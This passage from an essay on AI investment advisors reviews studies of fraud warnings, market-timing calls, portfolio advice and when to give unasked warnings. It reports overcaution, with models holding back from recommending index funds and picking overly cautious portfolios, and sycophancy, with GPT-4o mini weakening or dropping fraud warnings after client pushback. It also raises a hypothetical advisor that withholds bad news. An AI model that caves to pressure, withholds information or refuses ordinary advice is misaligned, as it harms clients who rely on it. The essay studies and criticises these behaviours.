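However, the models in FINSABER are old. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and the best bots were still far behind Metaculus's professionals a year later. Current models might trade much better. The right way to find out is to record their decisions now and compare them with later results, which the models can't have read about. *AI managed household portfolios* has tracked portfolios run by models including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in this way every day for nearly a year.

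Even a forward test like this takes a very long time to produce a clear result. Suppose an AI beats the index by an average of 2 percentage points a year, and its return typically differs from the index's by 10 points. Over one year, the random variation is five times as large as the AI's advantage. The accumulated advantage reaches twice the accumulated variation only after about 100 years. An AI could demonstrate its skill sooner by trading many unrelated positions, but not by making a single call on the whole market each year. The poor record of newsletters and tactical funds therefore remains a better guide to an AI's timing calls than any short run of success.

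### Fraud warnings

AI warnings look best on fraud. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) tested for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Developers train models partly on people's approval, so a model might tone down a warning for a client who is already excited about a bad investment.

Powdthavee tested seven leading models on twelve investments in 3,360 conversations, 40 for each combination of model and investment. Three investments were low-risk, such as an S&P 500 index fund, and three were legitimate but riskier, such as a peer-to-peer lending platform. The other six were frauds, ranging from schemes with mathematically impossible returns to offers that seemed credible but were statistically implausible. The client asked for an honest assessment in half of the conversations and was already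 enthusiastic in the other half. The client then pushed back in two more messages, for example by claiming to have done the research or saying that other people had invested.

A group of 1,201 people took the role of advisor in the same scenarios. They were not finance professionals, though more than three-quarters of them scored high on financial literacy. The table shows how often the models and the people endorsed each kind of investment in their first reply:

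| Type of investment | AI models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk and legitimate | 44% | 78% |
| Riskier but legitimate | 0.5% | 41% |
| Fraudulent | 0% | 13–14% |

No model endorsed a fraud in its first reply, and the client's enthusiasm barely changed the warnings. On a scale from 0 to 5, warnings about frauds averaged 4.57 for neutral clients and 4.64 for enthusiastic ones. Powdthavee had predicted that enthusiasm would weaken the warnings.

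The zero alone is less impressive than it seems, because an advisor who never endorsed anything would also get it. The models were far more reluctant than people to endorse a plain index fund. But they gave almost no warnings about the low-risk funds, which shows that they could tell the investments apart. They apparently didn't rate the index fund as dangerous, but still held back from recommending it. That reluctance can hurt the client with $10,000, who may leave the money in the bank after asking whether an index fund is sensible and getting a list of considerations.

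The middle row is harder to interpret. A lending platform or a high-yield bond fund suits some people and not others, so a 41% endorsement rate may be too high, but endorsing one in 200 is close to a blanket refusal. The strength of the warnings for these investments also varied, with an average score of 3.6 for Claude and 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Pressure from the client affected some models much more than others. After the first pushback, GPT-4o mini's warnings about frauds weakened by 2.3 points, and in one conversation it dropped the warning entirely and gave the client a checklist for going ahead. Llama's weakened by 0.8 points, while Claude's and Gemini's became slightly stronger. Only 9 of 3,350 replies were outright reversals. Continued pressure is therefore more likely to make a weak model stop warning about a fraud than to make it recommend one.

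People backed down more often than the AI systems did. Between 16% and 26% of people, depending on the type of fraud and how the client first asked, said they had stopped warning the client after the first pushback, while the AI systems stopped in 0% to 8% of conversations. The figures for people are less certain than the endorsement rates. When Powdthavee used a language model to code what people had written, the rates were lower, and more than a quarter of their second replies were off-topic, too short or contained no assessment. A paid advisor with a duty to the client would probably have tried harder. The experiment shows that an AI gives better fraud warnings than a financially literate friend, which is the relevant comparison for many people, but it doesn't show that an AI gives better warnings than a professional.

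An advisor can detect many frauds from facts that are already available. For example, a fund might promise 40% a year with no ups and downs. At that rate, $10,000 becomes about $289,000 in ten years and $242 million in thirty, so anyone who could do this would soon have no need for other people's savings. The advisor can work that out from the offer itself, and can also ask whether the fund is registered and where the returns come from. A stock market crash, by contrast, depends on what millions of investors will decide later, partly in response to news that doesn't exist yet, so an advisor can't predict it just by reading today's facts more carefully.

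An advisor can also spot a fraud without predicting the market better than others do, because the fraudster sets the terms of the offer and hopes the client won't check them. But fraudsters can adapt, for example by promising 12% instead of 40%. Most models gave weaker warnings about offers that were merely implausible, and Gemini's warnings weakened the most. Powdthavee's results may therefore overstate how well the same models would handle a fraud designed to get past them.

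### Choosing funds and portfolios

An advisor can also help clients without predicting anything. Baldinger (2026) found that users of an AI assistant moved 7.6 percentage points toward index funds and reduced the return they lost through poor choices by 0.43 percentage points. On $10,000, that is $43 in the first year. If the gain recurred every year and the money otherwise grew at 5%, the client would have about $2,300 more after twenty years.

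This gain is modest compared with what a perfectly timed sale would have earned in 2008. But the client can get it whatever the market does, and it doesn't depend on the AI knowing something other investors have missed. It also comes from answering the kind of question the client with $10,000 asked.

AI advice may affect whether people invest at all. In *The Double-Edged Mind*, Damm, Bauer and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 374 participants a chatbot, others a search engine and others no extra source of information. All of them could earn money from their decisions. Those with the chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and to stay in it. Human advisors in Canada had a similar effect but charged much more.

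Damm and colleagues also found that users could get an unbiased chatbot to confirm their existing beliefs by how they phrased their questions. Someone who asks "why are stocks about to crash?" will get reasons for a crash, and may come away more confident without learning that the opposite question would have brought reasons for a rise. An AI advisor that only answers the question as asked can therefore strengthen a user's belief in a market-timing prediction that it would never have made itself.

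AI's financial advice seems fairly good overall. In research by Choukhmane and co-authors, summarized by MIT Sloan, AI consistently told people to save while working, invest heavily in diversified stock funds and hold less in stocks after age 45, which is close to textbook advice. It did less well after setbacks such as losing a job, and it let portfolios drift from their intended mix.

Professional advisors may still recommend better portfolios than AI models do for some clients. King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* describes a comparison of nine models with 190 professionals. Each assessed the same ten fictional wealthy clients and picked from seven portfolios. Most of the models chose more cautious portfolios than the professionals did, but this reduced long-term volatility only slightly. It could cost a client up to £42,000 for every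 £100,000 invested over twenty years. A gap that large would arise if the professional's portfolio earned 5% a year and the AI's earned about 4.1%.

AI can make people more likely to own stocks and still recommend too few of them. Damm and colleagues compared the chatbot with a search engine or no help, while the King's study compared AI with a professional. Someone with no advisor may gain from an AI that is a little too cautious, because they might otherwise have stayed in cash, but someone who leaves a good advisor for the same AI could lose. Neither result supports training these models to give more warnings about ordinary stock funds.

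### Advice that turns on a few details

AI advice can be good on average even when the method behind it is crude. Research on *heuristic collapse* in AI investment advice has found that models base their recommendations on a few cues. A model that relied mostly on age and stated appetite for risk would give sensible advice to a typical 30-year-old who is comfortable with risk. But it might recommend the same stock-heavy portfolio to one who owes $8,000 on a credit card at 22% interest and may lose their job next month. Paying off the card would give that client a guaranteed 22% return, which no stock fund can offer.

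Researchers can test whether an AI advisor uses a client's details by changing one detail at a time. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) took this approach, giving the same 1,000 invented investors to GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 and asking each model to choose a conservative, balanced or aggressive portfolio for each investor. The profiles varied in risk tolerance, time horizon and other attributes. If a change in job security never alters a model's choice, the model is not using that information, even if its written explanations often mention the client's circumstances.

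Irrelevant details can also change the advice. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, asked models to choose between a safe asset and a risky one after showing them images unrelated to the payoffs. Pleasant images made the models 16.8 percentage points more likely to choose the risky asset. Zheng separately asked the models for the probability that the risky asset was good. The images hardly affected those answers, which stayed close to the correct values.

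An AI advisor can therefore be well calibrated and still give bad advice. Suppose a client uploads a cheerful brochure for a fund and asks how likely the fund is to lose money and whether to buy it. The advisor's estimate of the risk may be sound even though the brochure's photographs have biased its recommendation toward buying.

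## When a warning is worth its cost

A client can't decide what to do from a well-calibrated probability alone. A 20% chance of rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella but a poor reason to cancel a wedding. Weather forecasters use a simple rule for deciding when a forecast is worth acting on, and the same rule works for crashes and frauds.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that protecting yourself costs C whether or not the bad event happens, and that being caught unprotected costs a larger amount, L. If the event has probability p, going without protection costs p × L on average. Protection is therefore worthwhile when

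p > C ÷ L

*Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, a guide from the European weather centre ECMWF, recommends acting whenever the probability of the event exceeds the ratio of the cost of acting to the loss it would prevent. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply this rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each spend an hour running to help the boy, they lose $60 of work at $10 an hour. If a wolf takes three sheep worth $200 each, they lose $600. The ratio is 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10% likely, even though as many as 90% of his cries could be false alarms. On these numbers, the villagers in the fable were wrong to stop coming after two or three false alarms.

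### A crash signal that isn't good enough

The client with $10,000 could use the same rule to decide whether to hold cash instead of stocks for a year. Suppose, for illustration, that 11% of years are crash years, and that relative to cash, stocks lose 35% in a crash year and gain 10% in any other year. Stocks would then beat cash by about 5 percentage points a year on average.

Holding cash gives up a $1,000 gain in an ordinary year and avoids a $3,500 loss in a crash year. Selling breaks even when the expected loss it avoids equals the expected gain it gives up. If p is the chance of a crash, this happens when $3,500 × p = $1,000 × (1 − p), so p must be about 22%, twice the base rate.

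Now suppose the advisor has a signal that goes off before 60% of crash years, but also before 30% of ordinary years. Over 1,000 years, it would produce these results:

| | Crash year | Ordinary year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 66 | 267 | 333 |
| No warning | 44 | 623 | 667 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

A crash follows 66 of the 333 warnings, so about 80% are false alarms. A client who started each year with $10,000 and sold at every warning would avoid a $3,500 loss 66 times and miss a $1,000 gain 267 times. On average, they would end up about $108 worse off per warning than if they had stayed invested.

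The chance of a crash in a given year is about 20% after a warning and 7% without one, so an advisor could accurately tell a client that a crash is about three times as likely after a warning. Most people would probably take that as a reason to sell, and on average they would lose money by doing so.

Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives a quicker test. Divide the share of events that the signal catches by the share of uneventful periods in which it goes off anyway. Acting on the signal beats never acting only if the result is greater than

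[r ÷ (1 − r)] × [(1 − s) ÷ s]

Here r is the cost-loss ratio and s is the base rate. In the crash example the hurdle is 2.3, and the signal falls short with a score of 60 ÷ 30, or 2. It would pass if it caught 70% of crashes, or if it went off before only 25% of ordinary years. A warning repeated every year scores exactly 1, because it comes before every crash and every ordinary year. A saver who treated the ECB's warnings since 2014 as signals to sell would have had a signal close to this one.

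The signal falls just short of the threshold. If stocks lost 45% in a crash year, the threshold would fall to 18% and selling at every warning would pay. But the example assumes a better signal than valuations have provided. The assumed signal would explain about 4% of the variation in yearly returns, whereas valuation ratios have explained less than 1% of the variation in prices over a year.

### The threshold depends on the client

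The break-even probability is the cost of selling in an ordinary year, divided by the sum of that cost and the gain from selling in a crash year. Both amounts vary between clients:

| Client | Cost of selling if no crash comes | Gain from selling if one does | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $1,000 | $3,500 | 22% |
| Pays $200 in tax and trading costs | $1,200 | $3,300 | 27% |
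| Buys back late | $1,500 | $2,000 | 43% |
| Needs the money within a year | $1,000 | $9,000 | 10% |

The client who buys back late waits an extra six months after a false alarm, which costs another $500. After a real crash, they wait until the recovery is obvious and keep only $2,000 of the $3,500 they saved. Professional managers of tactical funds made this kind of mistake after the 2022 fall, so we can reasonably expect ordinary savers to make it too. With a threshold of 43%, almost no realistic signal would justify selling.

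The client who needs the money soon is saving for a house deposit. Losing a third of it could prevent them from buying the house, which they consider as bad as losing $9,000. Their threshold of 10% is below the 11% risk in an average year, so they should be in cash even without a warning. An advisor would help this client much more by asking when they need the money than by telling them about CAPE.

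Some clients also dislike large losses more than the dollar amounts suggest. Economists often model this with logarithms, so that halving someone's money hurts as much as doubling it pleases. The threshold then becomes

ln(1.10) ÷ [ln(1.10) − ln(0.65)] = 18%

This is just below the 20% chance of a crash after a warning. If the only choices were all stocks and all cash, this client should sell. But they would do better to keep about 30% in stocks, because stocks still earn about 1 percentage point more than cash on average after a warning. Risk aversion can justify a partial cut, much like the mild rule that did well in Pfau's simulations.

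Stephenson finds that fear of large losses also justifies more false alarms in weather forecasting. In his example, a hazard such as a freezing day occurs about once a month, and protection costs a tenth of the loss. The forecaster should warn on about 8% of the days without the hazard to minimize the average loss, and on 23% of them to limit the damage in the worst months. Unlike an investor, who can reduce risk by always holding less in stocks, a town can't have fewer roads, so it has to rely on warnings.

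### Walking away from a possible fraud

Suppose the client is considering putting $10,000 into a fund that might be a fraud. If the fund is genuine, it will earn 2 percentage points more than an index fund, or $200 over the year. If it is a fraud, the client will lose the full $10,000. Walking away is worthwhile if the chance of fraud is above 200 ÷ 10,200, or about 2%.

An advisor who correctly puts the chance of fraud at 10% will give nine false alarms for every real one. Clients should still listen, because walking away from ten such funds costs $1,800 in missed gains and saves $10,000. They can also do something cheaper, such as checking whether the fund is registered.

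A mistaken warning about a fund costs the client little because they can buy a similar one elsewhere, whereas someone who leaves the stock market has no close substitute for it. AI models are also good at detecting obvious frauds, so many of their warnings should concern offers that have far more than a 2% chance of being fraudulent. The threshold would be higher for an opportunity that is hard to replace, such as a job, because someone who wrongly rejects an offer as a scam could lose months of pay.

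### The advice that comes with the warning

The cost of a market warning depends on what it leads the client to do. Suppose a client with all their savings in stocks responds by moving $2,000 into cash. This costs about $100 in forgone returns in an average year. But without that cash, the client might have to put a $2,000 car repair on a credit card at 22% interest, which would cost $440 over a year. Keeping the cash is worthwhile if the chance of such a bill is above 100 ÷ 440, or about 23% a year, whether or not stocks crash.

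The client could instead sell part of the fund to pay for the repair. In an ordinary year this would work well and weaken the case for holding cash. After a 35% fall, though, they would have to sell shares that had been worth about $3,100 to raise $2,000.

Checking whether a client holds too much in stocks is similar. Someone two years from retirement with 95% of their savings in stocks would lose about a third of those savings in a crash year, compared with about a fifth if they held 60% in stocks. Cutting to 60% costs about 1.8 percentage points of return in an average year. The reason to cut anyway is that the client will soon live on this money, which is equally true when the market looks calm.

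A client who owns only a few companies can reduce risk by diversifying, without lowering their expected return. In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) found that an AI assistant on an American wealth management platform helped the least diversified users most. Their yearly loss from poor diversification fell by 1.01 percentage points, more than twice the average improvement. On $10,000, that is worth $101 a year, even without a crash.

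An advisor who tells a client to sell everything costs them $1,000 every time no crash follows. If the advisor instead mentions that prices are high and suggests checking the emergency fund, how much of the client's money is in stocks, and how many companies it is spread across, the client has something useful to do even if the warning is a false alarm.

### Whether people stop listening

False alarms may also make people ignore the next warning. In Carnation, Washington, a dam's warning siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake. A resident told Nautilus that she no longer trusts the siren and that if it sounded again, she would wait to find out whether the danger was real.

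*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which participants used overnight temperature forecasts and a decision aid to choose whether to salt a town's roads. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), one group received 29 false alarms in 45 recommendations to salt (64%), and another received 38 in 56 (68%). The second group trusted the advice less and was less likely to follow it, though the effect was moderate.

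A phone app is a closer comparison to an AI advisor. In *Check or reject* (von der Linde, Göcke and colleagues, 2025), people used a fire-warning app for two weeks. False alarms reduced their trust in the app and their intention to keep using it. But two weeks is short, and intending to stop using an app is weaker evidence than deleting it.

Evidence from real disasters is more mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found more tornado deaths and injuries in parts of the United States where false alarms were more common, using data from 1986 onward. *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties* (Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima, 2025) found a similar pattern in 127 Japanese municipalities during the 2018 floods. But the study had only one false-alarm rate for each of the four prefectures, so other differences between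 the prefectures could explain the result.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, found little sign that false alarms make people respond less to tornado warnings. They used four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and for roughly 30% of respondents, every recent warning in their county had been a false alarm. Yet the county's actual false alarm rate didn't predict whether people had taken shelter or other precautions. On average, people guessed that only 39% of warnings were false alarms. Those who guessed higher were slightly more likely to have acted, which is the opposite of a cry-wolf effect.

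These were people's own reports of what they had done, and the results of other surveys conflict with them. Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, surveyed 997 residents of Kyushu, Japan, and found that those who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate. As in the American surveys, people's beliefs about the false alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate. People apparently don't keep count, so an advisor can't assume that a good record will earn trust or that a poor one will lose it.

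The harm done by each false alarm may matter more than the number of false alarms. When no tornado followed a warning, Lim and colleagues' respondents mostly felt relief and gratitude, after perhaps an hour in a safe room. A client who sells on a warning before prices rise has lost $1,000 and may watch the loss grow for years. An advisor would probably lose more trust by giving such advice than the weather studies suggest.

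A forecaster who expects false alarms to make people respond less can wait for a higher probability of danger before warning them. Roulston and Smith model this by assuming that the share of villagers who come when the boy cries wolf equals the probability at which he starts to warn, so a 60% threshold brings 60% of them. If his forecasts are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, his best threshold rises from 10% to about 59%. But they also find that raising the threshold helps little when confident forecasts are rare. Crash forecasts are rarely confident, so an advisor who waited to be 59% sure would almost never give a warning.

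Roulston and Smith's other suggestion, to state the probability and let people decide for themselves, suits markets better. Insurance Journal reports that participants in the road-salting experiment trusted the forecasts more, and followed the advice more often, when they also saw a probability. For volcanoes, *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* proposes presenting alerts as signs of elevated risk, like fire-danger ratings, because people lose faith fastest in yes-or-no predictions that keep failing. A client who is told that crashes follow one warning in five has no reason to feel misled when the next year is calm.

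### One model advising millions

If 10,000 human advisors have 100 clients each, and each advisor has a 10% chance of wrongly telling clients to sell in a given year, about 100,000 clients will get bad advice every year. If one AI model advises all million clients and makes the same mistake equally often, then typically nobody will sell in nine years out of ten and everyone will sell in the other. The average number of clients who get bad advice is the same, but if each client has $10,000 in stocks, the single model's clients would try to sell $10 billion of stocks at about the same time.

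Human advisors also copy each other, as the Canadian advisors who chased the same recent winners did, so their mistakes are not independent either. And a developer can correct one model for all its users at once, which nobody can do for 10,000 advisors. But a client who uses AI may find it harder to get a second opinion. MoneySense's *Using AI for investing*, official guidance for investors in Singapore, warns that different AI tools often rely on the same models and data, so their answers may be variations of the same advice. The assistant in Baldinger's study, for example, ran on ChatGPT and Gemini. Some people would also act without a second opinion. In the FCA's survey of young British investors, 38% were happy to base an investment decision solely on what an AI told them, according to International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says*.

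If enough clients sell together, they get worse prices. Suppose the average client in the crash example sells at 5% below the price when the AI gave its advice. Selling now costs $1,500 in an ordinary year and gains $3,000 in a crash year, so the break-even probability rises from 22% to 33%. An AI advisor with millions of users therefore needs better evidence for a timing call than a newsletter with a few hundred subscribers.

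Financial authorities have raised related concerns, mostly about banks and funds rather than savers. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors financial risks for the G20, warned of "herd-like behavior" if too many institutions use the same AI models (Insurance Journal, 2025). According to an International Monetary Fund (IMF) article on interest.co.nz, some AI-based funds already adjust their holdings much faster than traditional ones, and future flash crashes may come from many AI systems reacting to the same information. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, the IMF's Adrian (2026) argued that AI could make instability faster and more correlated without policy action, but that early action could make the financial system more resilient.

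Regulators don't always treat correlated advice as a top risk. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, told G20 finance ministers that frontier AI was among the most pressing emerging risks. InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (2026) lists high valuations, rising borrowing by retail investors and cyberattacks as the main concerns of the Board and two North American regulators.

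Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists common worries, including that firms will take the same positions because they use the same models, but argues that an analysis of systemic risk must identify the underlying weaknesses a trigger would expose, not just list triggers. Borrowing is one such weakness. The Bank of England gives the example of Archegos, an investment firm that collapsed in 2021 after making large bets on technology companies with borrowed money. A million savers who own an index fund outright can sell in a panic, but no lender can force them to. If their selling pushed down prices, though, investors who had borrowed could be forced to sell.

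Nobody has yet seen how a market behaves when most investors follow AI advice, because AI-driven investing does not yet account for a major share of trading. The economist Andrew Lo and colleagues therefore had to use simulations to study what could happen as more investors rely on AI. Klement (2026) discusses their work in *The downside of AI for investment analysis*.

Correlated advice could also steady the market if the advice is to diversify and stay invested. Suppose a million clients each have $6,000 in stocks and $4,000 in bonds, and their AI advisor tells them to keep that 60/40 split. If stocks fall 30%, each client has $4,200 in stocks out of $8,200, and must buy $720 of stocks to get back to 60%. Without the AI having to predict anything, the clients would together buy $720 million of stocks while frightened investors are selling.

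Baldinger's finding that AI users moved toward index funds gives this argument some support, though it covers only one platform and not market prices. Diversification also has to extend beyond the most popular index. According to the Bank of England, AI-related companies made up 44% of the S&P 500 in October 2025, up from about 26% in late 2022. If an AI advisor put all its clients into an S&P 500 fund, they would own shares in hundreds of companies, but almost half their money would still depend on the AI boom.

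## When an AI advisor should speak without being asked

An advisor who is asked for the cheapest index fund can answer the question, add context or raise a new subject. "The cheapest charges 0.03% a year" is an answer. "Your broker also charges $10 per purchase" is context, because it affects what the client will pay. "US stocks are near their most expensive since 1999" is a new subject. It's true, but it applies equally to every US stock fund on the client's list.

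An AI advisor needs the least justification for speaking when the client has asked a question, because the client has already decided that the information is worth having and knows what they want it for. If the advisor is unsure, it can still answer and say how unsure it is.

Context must also be able to change the client's choice, so the history of index funds would not qualify. The broker's charge easily qualifies, because someone who invests the $10,000 in monthly installments over a year would pay $120 in purchase charges, 40 times the fund's yearly fee of $3.

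When an advisor raises a new subject, it is choosing what the client should think about. People reasonably assume that anyone who brings up a subject unprompted has a reason, so the client will take an unprompted remark about high prices as advice to act. The advisor therefore needs grounds for believing that the client should act, as well as for believing that prices are high. It also needs a reason to pick this subject over others, since the client might gain more from hearing about credit card debt or taxes.

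Knowing more about a client can make an otherwise unrelated warning relevant to the client's question. If the client has mentioned needing the $10,000 for a house deposit next spring, the risk that stocks will fall directly affects whether they should buy any stock fund at all.

### What developers ask of their models

Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models, Claude should offer relevant information unasked unless something outweighs this, such as danger to other people, a business's legitimate reasons for withholding the information, or the information not being useful enough to include. The last exception probably covers the CAPE remark, though a model could easily interpret it either way.

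Anthropic also wants Claude to be calibrated, which helps it word a warning but helps much less in deciding whether to give one. An advisor could attach an accurate probability to every risk it mentions and still mention far too many. The constitution is meant for general-purpose models, and Anthropic has some specialized models that don't fully fit it, so a dedicated finance product might follow different rules.

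OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI revised it in October 2026 because more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage most relevant to unasked warnings, which says the model should consider how a user might react if they knew more, noticed a consequence they had missed or took longer to think. For example, the model can warn someone about to send an angry email that they might regret it later. But it shouldn't treat its guess about what the person will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

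Under this rule, an advisor could remind a client that stocks sometimes lose half their value, but it could not quietly steer the client into a bond fund just because it expected them to panic in a crash.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The angry email example seems open to the same complaint, because the sender loses almost nothing by waiting an hour and can reread the draft and judge it for themselves. A client who hears that the market looks expensive can't check the advisor's judgment that way, and could miss years of returns by waiting.

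The Spec also has new rules on what a model remembers about its users. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available." It should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is out of date or the model has misread it. OpenAI wrote this mainly about personal details, but the same reasoning applies to CAPE, which an advisor could bring up in every conversation about stocks.

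The article also describes something closer to a good warning. An AI agent pays someone's bills automatically but asks first if a payee's bank details have changed. The change is specific and possibly a sign of fraud, and checking it takes a minute.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue on their own. This matters when one model advises millions of savers. Suppose an advisor withheld bad news from clients who asked about it, in order to prevent a wave of selling. It might steady the market, but it would harm the clients who trusted it.

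All of this describes OpenAI's aims. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

The most detailed guidance on advice comes from Forethought, a research group that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, rather than from a large developer. Its *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) offers draft text that a developer could add to its own guidance. The note presents its conclusions as very tentative, based on a couple of days' work. Under the draft, the bar for raising a new consideration depends on the stakes and on how receptive the user is likely to be. The advisor should say when it is changing the subject, and should hold back if the user would find the remark preachy or irrelevant.

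The author wrote ideal replies to several scenarios and compared them with those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In one, a senator's aide asks which of a dozen health bills to prioritize, given that the senator wants to pass bills and please voters. The author wanted the advisor to answer based on those goals and then separately mention a pandemic preparedness bill that could do a lot of good but win few votes. A couple of the models mentioned the bill's impact, but only in passing. In higher-stakes scenarios, the models tended to start a detailed analysis when they should have asked whether the person was deciding too quickly or without enough help.

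Stakes and receptiveness matter, but the decision to give a market warning should also depend on how likely the advisor is to be right, which the draft leaves out. Someone's life savings are always high stakes, so on stakes alone an advisor might warn about a crash every day. A client who is excited about a bad investment is both the least receptive and the most in need of a warning, so receptiveness is a better guide to wording a serious warning than to whether to give one.

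Forethought also suggests asking whether the user would thank the advisor, now or in hindsight, for questioning how they see a decision. With market warnings, whether a client is grateful in hindsight depends mostly on luck. A client who sold stocks on an advisor's warning in late 2007 would have been grateful by 2009, while one who sold on the ECB's warning in 2014 would not, even if both warnings were equally well reasoned. A fairer test is whether the client would be glad of the warning if they knew how often such warnings had been right.

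### How people respond to unasked advice

Unasked help can make people feel less competent. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 American workers to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. Some imagined asking for help, while others imagined a message popping up with an offer of help. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. Participants then rated how much the helper made them doubt their own competence and how willing they would be to accept the help:

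| Helper | Threat to sense of competence | Willingness to accept help |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague, asked | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Colleague, unasked | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT, asked | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT, unasked | 2.70 | 4.91 |

People found help from ChatGPT more threatening when they hadn't asked for it, and they were less willing to accept it. But whether they had asked explained less than 1% of the variation in how threatened they felt by the AI's help, and an unrequested offer from ChatGPT was no more threatening than one from a colleague.

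A second experiment, with 571 workers, tested whether asking permission helps. An AI add-on for PowerPoint either offered to help and waited for an answer or delivered a draft without asking. People felt about equally threatened by both. An advisor that begins with "May I mention something about risk?" may therefore gain little over one that makes the point in a sentence.

These results probably overstate the problem for an AI advisor. Participants only imagined being helped, with a task that Harari and Amir chose partly because colleagues would judge them on it. The client with $10,000 has already started the conversation and may not mind knowing less about investing than the advisor. The pop-up also offered only general help, whereas a warning that a fund isn't registered gives the client information they can use. The study is a reason to keep unasked remarks short and useful, but only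 a weak reason to leave them out.

People can welcome warnings without acting on them. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that flagged problems in a chatbot's replies, such as flattery or overconfidence. After two weeks, nearly all reported being more aware of the possible harms of AI, but their behavior didn't clearly change. *Safety Nudges* also cites earlier research in which people paid less attention to warnings that were repeated or poorly suited to the situation. The tool also flags replies that go beyond the user's request in a way that creates unnecessary risk or confusion, so it might flag an unprompted remark about CAPE.

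Some users have the opposite problem and hand over their judgment to the AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were much higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships.

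In one pattern the study found, users treated the AI as an authority over their daily lives, including their finances, and wrote things like "you know better than me." Some sent messages the AI had drafted and later regretted it. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because a conversation rarely shows what the person did next. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, though the company has little commercial reason to exaggerate such a finding.

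An advisor often can't tell whether a client will resent an unsolicited remark or obey it. It should therefore word the remark so that even a client who follows it without thinking will probably be fine. For example, it should say "Keep a few months' expenses in cash before you invest the rest" rather than "Stocks are at their most expensive since 1999", because the obvious way to follow the second remark is to sell.

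### Three possible policies

One policy is for the advisor to say whatever it believes, which is appealing because it is honest. Adults can weigh an opinion, and an advisor that filters its opinions gives its developer a lot of power over what people hear. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that people trust mentors and therapists partly because they are willing to say unwelcome things. A client might reasonably feel cheated to learn that the advisor had expected poor returns and kept quiet.

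Honesty doesn't require the advisor to mention every belief. This matters especially for opinions about the market, because the client can't easily tell a well-founded one from a guess. When a friend predicts a crash, the client usually knows the friend's history of such opinions and can discount the prediction accordingly. An AI advisor may sound as sure about next year's stock prices as it does about mortgage fees, which it can look up. Adding "I might be wrong" to both claims wouldn't help the client tell which is more reliable.

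The developer could instead forbid opinions about markets. This rule would prevent bad timing calls, stop one model from sending millions of clients in the same direction, and be simple to explain. It would also help the developer avoid blame. OpenAI (2025) listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its aims in an earlier version of the Spec.

The ban covers good advice along with bad. "Don't put next year's house deposit in stocks" and "don't borrow to buy one company's shares" are both opinions about markets, but neither requires forecasting prices. A ban also leaves clients who ask directly without an answer, and some will take the question to a newsletter or a stranger on social media who will predict a crash. Allowing exceptions for cases like these would turn the ban into a set of conditions for giving opinions.

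The third policy is to speak when certain conditions hold. For a new subject, these seem to be the main ones:

1. The remark could change what the client does.
2. The advisor has good evidence for this kind of claim, either from its own record or from well-established base rates.
3. The client probably hasn't taken it into account already.
4. Acting on the remark would probably leave the client better off, even after counting the times it turns out to be wrong.

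The fourth condition restates the cost-loss rule. High stakes can lower the probability of harm needed to justify a warning, but they can't improve the advisor's estimate of how likely the harm is. A crash would be terrible for many clients, but the advisor still can't predict one. A warning about an unregistered fund promising 40% a year meets all four conditions, while a warning to sell because CAPE is high fails the second and usually the fourth.

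The best argument for conditions is that they let the advisor treat these two warnings differently. The strongest objection is that they leave a lot to the advisor's judgment, including what the client already knows and would do. An advisor that misjudges this can patronize the client, for example by explaining to an experienced investor that shares can fall. It can also use the conditions as an excuse to keep quiet, which is harder to notice because the client never sees the warning.

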